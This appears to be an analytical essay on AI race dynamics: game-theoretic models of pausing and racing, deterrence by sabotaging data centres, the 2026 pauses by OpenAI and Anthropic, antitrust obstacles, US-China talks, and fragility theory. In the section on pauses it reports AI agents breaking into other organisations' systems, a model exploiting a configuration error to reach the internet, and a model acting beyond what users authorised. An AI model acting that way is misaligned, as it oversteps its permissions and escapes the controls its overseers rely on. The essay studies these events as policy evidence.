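Roussel and colleagues call the left situation "Preemption", the middle one "Trust" and the right one "Safe Harmony". A smaller prize for winning, or a more random contest, makes a pause easier to reach.

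A fourth situation, "Subversion", can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states followed the same policy. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe. The weaker state races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. A cautious leader can thus give a less cautious rival its best chance of winning. If C is below 1.35, both states race, and if it is above 3.56, both pause.

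The preprint describes a mutual pause as a moratorium, but in its formulas a pause still ends with one state winning safely. A leader that pauses keeps its 88 percent chance of supremacy. Under a real moratorium nobody would win, so the leader would give up far more than it does in the model. For equally capable states the difference may be small, since each might value parity at about halfway between winning and losing.

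Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments see increasing harm in losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the safety institutes that several countries founded, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. We also can't infer from public alarm what value a government would give C, or whether it would keep to that value when a rival seemed about to win.

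### The Manhattan Trap

The case for restraint may not require an estimate of how much harm losing control would do. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main reason for racing is also a reason against it. That reason is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. A rival that believed this would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres while it still could.

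Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. It might hide its progress, but a project this large would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Espionage creates a similar problem, because rivals will keep up if their spies can steal the research and will have more reason to attack if they can't.

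The belief that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage also implies that losing control is more likely. If capability rose gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the new system. Even a system that stayed under control would threaten American democracy, because the few people who commanded it could overpower the country's institutions as easily as they could defeat a foreign army.

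Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff table. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table fits their description only if the second number in each cell belongs to the state choosing the row.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in nine. The threshold in the earlier stag hunt was three in four. They infer that verification could make cooperation possible even if it is far from perfect. However, the one-in-nine threshold depends on payoffs they chose for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

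Another of their examples is less comforting. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will then build it. A treaty would change their minds only if it lowered their estimate for China below 10 percent, so the argument still depends on how well a treaty can reassure them.

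The danger to democracy may also be a weak deterrent. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about their survival, but leaders make the decisions, and a leader who expected to control the superintelligence might welcome the extra power. The argument is more persuasive to citizens and legislatures than to an ambitious president or party chairman.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification than Vaynman and Volpe. They agree that limits on AI in general would probably fail, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This is doubtful, because the firms that say they want to build superintelligence also sell AI products trained in the same data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would become harder if better algorithms allowed smaller training runs or developers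 could spread them over many sites.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack can keep the peace. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. Since the attempt would probably fail, the state would have little reason to try.

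The prisoner's dilemma at the start shows how this could work. A side that built the weapon alone gained 3 units, and its rival lost 5. Suppose the rival has a 70 percent chance of sabotaging the weapon, in which case the builder loses the 2 units it spent. Building alone now loses 0.5 units on average, so holding back is better. A side that holds back while its rival builds now loses 1.5 units on average instead of 5, which is less than the 2 units it would lose by building as well. Both sides therefore hold back, whether or not they trust each other.

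Sabotage could also destroy a lead that a cheater had built in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only punishment for cheating is that the rival starts to race, and the cheater keeps its lead. If the rival could remove that lead, secret racing would benefit the cheater less, and pacing could last even if cheating took longer to detect.

But the threat restrains a state only if the state believes it. In the example, an attack saves the saboteur 3.5 units on average. Suppose the attack also had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war in which the saboteur would lose 50 units. The average loss from war would be 5 units, more than the attack saves, so the saboteur would do better not to attack. A builder who knew this could go ahead, and both sides would face the original prisoner's dilemma again. The threat is therefore least credible between nuclear powers, where a war could do the most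 damage.

The rivals would also need to agree on what would provoke an attack. AI capability rises through many training runs, most of which also serve ordinary commercial purposes. A state that attacked too early might start a war over a harmless product, but if it waited too long, the project might already have succeeded. Each side would be tempted to go as close to provoking an attack as it thought safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites *Refining MAIM* (2025), a reply by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

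Katzke and Futerman consider the same possibility of attack, but mainly as a way a war could begin. They cite a series of simulation games in which players whose countries were falling behind in AI regularly resorted to military conflict. The games are weak evidence about what governments would do, because players do not have to live with the consequences. But they suggest that people who understand the threat of attack may carry it out instead of being deterred by it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

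Katzke and Futerman also think a treaty might need no special enforcement, because each state's fear of conflict could be enough to make it comply. This would be true only if leaders on every side agreed with Katzke and Futerman about the danger. A leader who expected to win safely, or who doubted that the rival would fight, would have less reason to comply.

### Where the models might fail

These models have only two players, but several firms and at least two states are developing advanced AI. In the Fudenberg and Koh pacing model, the danger depends on whichever developer is furthest ahead. If two firms pace and a third races, the danger begins when the third firm passes the safety threshold. Pacing by the other two delays this only if the third firm was behind them. If it was seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated Chinese models to be on average, their pacing might delay the danger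 by a few months.

Agreement is sometimes possible even among many players. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that one of their results holds for any number of firms. If all the firms are rational and each sees immediately when another stops, none of them will go beyond a certain level of technology. When one firm stops there, the others follow, because the last firm left would rather stop than carry on alone. But this fails if even one firm refuses to stop. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states to their model would make a pause harder to achieve.

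The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone in the race, but some AI disasters would not. Suppose disasters occur at a rate of 0.9, and half of them would end the firms' profits while the rest would harm only the public. The hazard to the firms is then 0.45. With g = 0.5, this is below the lower cutoff, so the firms would race, although they would pace if every disaster ruined them. A disaster that ruined only the firm responsible would restrain its rival even less, because the rival would gain its customers.

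In *Racing to Ruin*, a shared disaster means the collapse of the industry, so it need not kill anyone. An accident that led governments to shut down every AI laboratory would count, even if only one firm had caused it. Liability laws that made firms pay for the harm they do to the public would also raise the hazard they face. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of losses to society.

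The hardest assumption to meet may be that the rivals agree on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose g is 0.5 and one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 while the other puts it at 0.3. The worried firm would pace if its rival did, but the confident firm expects to earn more by racing whatever the worried firm does. An agreement to pace can last only if the least worried firm's estimate is above the lower cutoff. Researchers are far from agreeing on the risk. In a survey that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more.

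The firms would also have to agree on where the safety threshold is. In the model everyone can see it, but in practice nobody has a measure of safety that can be compared with a measure of capability. A firm that wants to speed up has reason to judge its own safety work generously and to distrust a rival's warnings, since the rival might profit if others slowed down. Evidence that did not come from a competitor, such as an accident that every developer could examine, would be more likely to persuade the least worried firm.

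## What happened when AI developers and governments tried to slow down

In 2026 two of the leading AI firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. AI firms often say that nobody can slow down alone, which is false if it means that no firm ever will. It could still be true that a firm can stop for a short time, but not for long enough to make much difference while its rivals carry on.

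A firm can pause alone, promise to pause under certain conditions, or join its rivals in calling for everyone to slow down. Governments can also agree on a limit. Only a pause by one firm tests the claim directly, because that firm slows down while its rivals do not. A promise or a joint call requires little sacrifice until somebody acts on it, and under a binding agreement nobody would have to slow down alone.

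### Pauses by single firms

Both firms paused work in August, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused again in September, when one of its models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

| Firm and month | What it stopped | For how long |
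|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| **OpenAI, August** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| **Anthropic, August** | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| **OpenAI, September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

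OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The length of the September pause comes from a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI paused for 11 days without waiting for its competitors to stop as well. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months, and 11 days is only about 5 percent of that. OpenAI's American rivals were closer, so it may have lost more ground to them. The pause covered training and internal use, so it did not necessarily interrupt sales.

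OpenAI ended its September pause once it had made repairs, and it decided for itself when it was ready. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

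Holding back a nearly finished product can cost more than pausing training, because the firm gives up sales. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

The decision may still have been good business. Few customers want a program that does things they did not ask for, and OpenAI was already selling an earlier version of Astra. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so firms have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour. His argument is weaker for harms that customers do not notice or suffer themselves, such as when a model that works perfectly for them also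 makes a stranger's cyberattack easier.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence of competitive pressure, because the company publicly gave up a promise and made the replacement depend on its rivals' progress.

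A condition like this would seldom require anyone to stop. If every firm adopted it, only the leader could have to pause, and in a close race no firm would be far enough ahead for the condition to apply. The policy would therefore be least likely to require a pause when firms were under the most pressure to cut corners.

Anthropic paused some of its work in August, even though it had weakened the pledge six months earlier. This is only one case, but a recent accident seems to have influenced the company more than its written policy did.

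Conditional promises also depend on whether rivals believe them. In January the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. By November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

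The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the January one was about a pause that everyone joined, and Amodei may think such a pause will never happen. But a rival will find it harder to trust the January promise when the person who made it calls a pause undesirable.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. They said each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

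The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so people who disagreed about whether AI was already moving too fast could sign the same text. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI firm Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Players in a stag hunt lack common knowledge. A researcher who privately wants to slow down, but thinks everyone else wants to race, learns from a thousand signatures that many people at rival firms are worried too.

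But most of the signers do not decide how fast their employers develop AI, and those who commented spoke only for themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI did briefly pause some of its training within weeks.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading firm gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
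2. Firms in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress unchecked, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if firms used the time to make their systems safer. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step.

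OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Zuckerberg did not support the call. He distinguished refusing to build better cars from refusing to sell faster ones until they were safe.

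Nobody committed to a particular speed in these replies. The measure Altman accepted, working with evaluators, was the only one a firm could take without its rivals. Evaluators would not slow a firm down by themselves, but they could make a later promise to slow down easier to believe. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them by November.

Anthropic also announced its first numerical limit. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic called this an experiment and a "first small step".

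The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the step is far too small. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He thinks the driver needs to stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waiting periods would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic's staff and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

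The wait could still be useful if evaluators spent the two weeks testing the new model before it helped build its successor. Extending the wait would also be easier than introducing it. But 84 days is far less than the year or two that Amodei wanted.

### Why competition law makes agreement harder

Firms that agree to slow down could be breaking American law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing or agreements that do nothing but limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

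*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a promise to produce less. If it did, even a compelling safety argument would probably fail. The firm cites a 1978 case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence.

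The wording of an agreement could greatly affect how a court treats it. Holland & Knight distinguishes between firms promising to slow down together and firms promising to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A court would view the joint research agreement more favorably, but that agreement would not stop any firm from racing.

Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe help competition and are lawful. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division, has suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any leading AI firm with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares such cooperation with the sharing of technical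 information about cyberattacks, which guidance from 2014 allowed. That guidance covers warnings about threats and does not necessarily protect an agreement about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

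Four subscribers to AI services had already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the firms agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for. Their evidence includes the July statement and the public replies to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement, because endorsing a rival's view is not obviously the same as making a commitment to that rival.

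The plaintiffs do not object to a firm slowing down by itself. American law thus leaves firms free to slow down alone, which hurts them most, but makes it legally risky to slow down together. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this problem because they need no agreement, and each watches how fast the other is going and responds. But real firms would need to see into each other's laboratories to do this, and antitrust lawyers advise them not to exchange detailed information about their plans.

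There are good reasons for the law to be strict. According to Clubic, a group of carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than European law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI firms with permission to set a common safety standard could likewise agree not to exceed it.

A statute that limited every firm's speed would avoid most of these problems, because the firms would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other. Amodei proposed one in November. His outline includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the firms, a set pace for frontier AI development, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

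### What governments did

President Trump did not want such limits. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast the companies develop AI.

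Four days earlier, the White House had announced a dialogue with China about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one keeps the term "AI". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by or in November.

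Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

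Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Besides their statement about human control of military AI, they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together. The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

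An incident channel between the US and China could keep one government from mistaking a runaway program for an attack, and news of real accidents might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. The channel would not limit either country's progress in AI. Each government could report only the accidents it knew about, however. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would need to make their own firms report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

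Chinese officials also had a reason to distrust American talk of slowing down. Amodei wants a slowdown that does not let China overtake the United States, and he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese firms, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The state newspaper China Daily called his plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

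Amodei's position is coherent from an American point of view, because if chip controls lengthen the American lead, American firms can use more of it to work on safety. But the same controls make a joint limit less attractive to China, because China would be agreeing to stay behind, as Japan did under the naval treaties until 1934. China might still agree if it feared an AI disaster enough, or if the United States offered something in return, such as access to chips.

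Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a rival that close may race even when the leader pauses.

### Competing explanations

Observers drew different conclusions from the pauses of August and September. Optimists can point out that firms stopped valuable work while their rivals were free to continue, and that these firms remained in the race. If competitive pressure were as strong as the industry claims, the pauses should not have happened. But a firm that can stay competitive after losing two weeks may not be able to do so after losing six months.

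A more sceptical view is that firms stop only after something has gone wrong, and only until they have fixed it. If so, pauses should closely follow accidents, cover the kind of work that caused them, and end without changing the general pace. The August and September pauses fit this well. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well because it followed internal tests rather than an accident, though OpenAI was still dealing with the earlier accidents at the time. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the best counterexample, since it applies to every future frontier model whether or not anything has gone wrong, though it is very short.

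Others think calls for restraint protect the firms that make them. Clubic reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said their request for an exemption was a pretext for building a cartel. If everyone slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead and spend less to defend it. New rules can also be harder on a small firm than on a large one that already employs lawyers and safety staff.

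If this view is right, the leaders would ask for restraint and their challengers would oppose it. Zuckerberg's response fits, and so does the request for an exemption. But Musk, whose company is outside Sacks's duopoly, supported the call, as did the chief scientist of Zuckerberg's AI division, who signed the July statement. A cynical leader would also be unlikely to shelve its new model or stop training. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible but also to keep releasing impressive products.

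The firms' motives matter less than which developers each measure would burden. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it burdens leaders but not challengers. Requiring developers to house a team of evaluators would burden challengers more than leaders if the rule covered small firms too. The effect of an antitrust exemption would depend on whether firms used it to set a safety standard or to decide who may compete. Regulators can therefore take the charge of self-interest seriously without rejecting every proposal to slow down.

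The sceptical explanation fits the pauses best. The optimists would have a stronger case if a firm that had not had a recent accident held back a marketable model for months rather than days while a close rival kept going.

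## What fragility means and how racing produces it

The accidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work in 2026 did not ruin either firm. Whether a firm could survive a larger accident depends on how fast the harm grows as accidents get bigger. A firm is fragile if an accident twice as large does more than twice as much harm, and it can stay fragile for years without any visible sign.

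### Harm that accelerates

Suppose the daily harm to a machine equals the square of the load on it. A steady load of 10 does 100 units of harm. If the load alternates between 5 and 15, the harm alternates between 25 and 225 and averages 125, although the average load is still 10. More generally, if the load swings by d above and below an average of m, the average harm is m² + d², so swings of 8 would add 64 units. If harm were ten times the load instead, the swings would add no harm on average, because the lighter days would offset the heavier ones.

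*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) defines fragility more formally, as how much a wider spread of outcomes adds to the losses beyond a chosen breaking point. Suppose a firm's yearly profit varies around its normal level in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, and the firm goes bankrupt if profit falls more than $20 million below normal. Counting years at or above normal as zero, its average shortfall is $3.99 million, of which $0.54 million comes from years bad enough to bankrupt it. If the standard deviation rises to $11 million, the average shortfall grows by $0.40 million, and $0.30 million of that comes from years bad enough to bankrupt the firm. The firm's fragility at this breaking point is $0.30 million divided by $0.40 million, or about 0.75.

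In this framework, accelerating harm causes fragility and can be used to detect it, but does not define it. Taleb and Douady prove that a system is more fragile than the source of its shocks if its harm accelerates in the range of severe shocks and the breaking point is far enough from normal. The comparison also depends on which breaking point one chooses, so one bridge can be more fragile than another in a strong wind but less fragile in a hurricane.

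Their test needs no estimate of how likely each shock is. You move one input of a forecast up and down by the same amount and check whether the bad change hurts more than the good change helps. In one of their examples, a government expects unemployment of 9 percent and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 percent unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 percent it would be 550 billion. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so a forecast that treats 9 percent as certain is too low by 112.5 billion.

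Taleb and Douady also argue that small shocks must do disproportionately less harm than large ones to anything that has lasted. The earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If harm were proportional to size, together they would have destroyed every building long ago. A record of harmless small shocks is therefore poor evidence of how much harm a large one would do.

### Risk, brittleness, robustness, resilience and antifragility

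Risk depends on both how likely a shock is and how much harm it would do. A porcelain cup in a locked cabinet is fragile but at little risk, because nothing is likely to hit it. The same is true of an AI model that nobody uses. A popular launch raises the risk even though the model is the same.

Engineers call a material brittle if it breaks suddenly instead of bending first. AI researchers use the word for models that work well in familiar conditions and fail badly in others. But a brittle part can make the whole system less fragile. A fuse, for example, is brittle by design and protects a house by breaking before the wiring catches fire.

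Robustness, the ability to keep working under a shock, usually has a limit. A five-metre sea wall keeps a town dry in ordinary storms, so people build houses on the low ground behind it, and a six-metre wave then does far more damage than it would have done before the wall was built. Taleb and Douady consider systems like this especially fragile to mistakes about the size of shocks. Jin and Lee (2025) similarly argue in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* that developers can gain false confidence when a model passes a fixed set of tests, because conditions change afterwards and attackers look for whatever the tests missed.

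Resilience is the ability to recover from a shock, and it varies with the kind of shock. A developer that restores its service within an hour of every crash is resilient to crashes, but it has no similar way to recover if a thief publishes its model's weights.

"Antifragile" is Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks. Taleb and Douady require an antifragile thing to have limited losses as well as large possible gains, so the term means more than the opposite of fragile. Their example of natural selection shows that the idea can be hard to apply. A harsh environment leaves a stronger mix of species by killing the weak ones, which gain nothing. An industry could likewise grow safer each time one of its firms failed, even if every firm in it remained fragile.

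### Four things that can be fragile

An AI race can make at least four things fragile, and people who argue about it often have only one in mind.

| What is fragile | A possible shock | How the harm can accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **The product** | An unfamiliar task | One error spoils every later step |
| **The developer** | An accident or a theft | Repairs pile up when they are most urgent |
| **The relation between rivals** | A false alarm | Each side's precautions look like preparations to attack |
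| **Society** | An outage of a widely used system | The backups depend on the same system |

Making a product more reliable can leave its users less able to cope when it fails. Suppose a company's ordering program fails once a week, and each failure stops work for only an hour because the staff switch to paper. A better version fails only once a year, so the company stops printing forms and the staff forget how to use them. The yearly failure then stops work for two weeks. The program is more reliable, but the company now loses 80 working hours a year instead of 52, and loses them all at once.

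Similarly, limited liability means a developer's owners cannot lose more than they invested, however large the accident. Taleb and Douady class a bet with a fixed maximum loss as robust. But losses beyond the maximum fall on customers and bystanders.

Missile defences can protect one country while making its relationship with a rival more dangerous. Defences that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after being hit, so the country that has them has more reason to strike first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited such defences. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that the purpose of Cold War arms control was to remove or limit whatever made both sides less stable.

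### Slack, shared parts and tight coupling

Competition can accompany a failure without causing it. Whether it was a cause depends on what the same developer would have done without a rival. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk came from a Soviet weapons programme ten years after the United States, its main rival, had shut down its own. The pace of American work therefore cannot explain the leak, though the secrecy that went with the rivalry may have kept outsiders from noticing poor safety.

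The most obvious way a race makes a product fragile is by leading developers to shorten testing. This causes fragility mainly when they skip tests of unusual conditions, because faults that occur under normal conditions are soon found in use.

A race also discourages slack, meaning spare time, staff and equipment. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and one worker handles them. If the worker is busy for a share u of the time, the average number of unfinished jobs is u / (1 − u). That is 4 jobs for a worker who is busy 80 percent of the time, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. A worker who alternates between long spells at 70 and 90 percent averages 5.7 unfinished jobs, compared with 4 at a steady 80 percent. Taleb and Douady suggest the same kind of comparison for airports. If a 10 percent rise in traffic adds more to journey times than a 10 percent fall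 takes off, the airport has too little slack.

A firm in a race has an extra reason to keep its engineers and chips busy, because leaving them idle slows it down. But a monopolist can also save money by cutting spare capacity, so a lack of slack doesn't prove that competition caused it.

When systems share a part, one fault can make them all fail at once. Suppose two hospitals each lose their records system on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both are down on the same day only once in 10,000 days, and patients can usually go to the other hospital. If both hospitals rent the same AI system and it causes every outage, both are down on one day in 100. *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (2020) argues that links like this accumulate as systems grow more sophisticated, and that people overlook the resulting fragility because it does not belong to any single part.

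Racing developers have good reason to buy the same chips and copy methods that already work, since alternatives would take longer. But competition can reduce this kind of fragility. When several developers offer different models, customers can switch if one fails, which they couldn't do under a monopoly.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however careful the operators are. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody planned. They are also tightly coupled, with little slack and no easy substitute for a broken part, so a failure spreads before anyone can understand it. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it starts. Many health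 care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

A software company that releases changes once a month, after a week of tests, is loosely coupled. If it lets AI agents write, approve and release changes within minutes, a bad change can reach every customer before anybody has read it. A race encourages this because the delays that would contain a fault also slow the company down.

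Tight coupling can also arise without a race. Perrow's main case was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station which was not racing a competitor. He also thought that some industries had become less tightly coupled with experience, such as air traffic control, where better organisation and equipment helped. Operators have less time to gain that experience when a technology changes every few months.

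### Code that people write faster than they can review

Some of the most detailed evidence about speed and checking comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

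| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests, relative to early 2025** | 1 | 3.1 |
| **People reviewing them, relative to early 2025** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Share that a person reviewed** | 89% | 68% |
| **Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Share that an automated tool reviewed** | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes in total than before, because the volume had tripled. But the number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 out of every 100 in early 2025 to 99 out of the equivalent 310 later.

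If human reviewers had been catching many faults that the automated tools missed, more faults should have slipped through when human checking decreased. But in the company's records, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository within two weeks than a new feature. This is evidence against the view that faster work with less human checking soon leads to worse products.

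He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower damage. Counting reversals misses many defects, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have applied its "created by AI" label more often to safe changes. Reversals became a smaller share of the total, but each developer made about 1.4 times as many.

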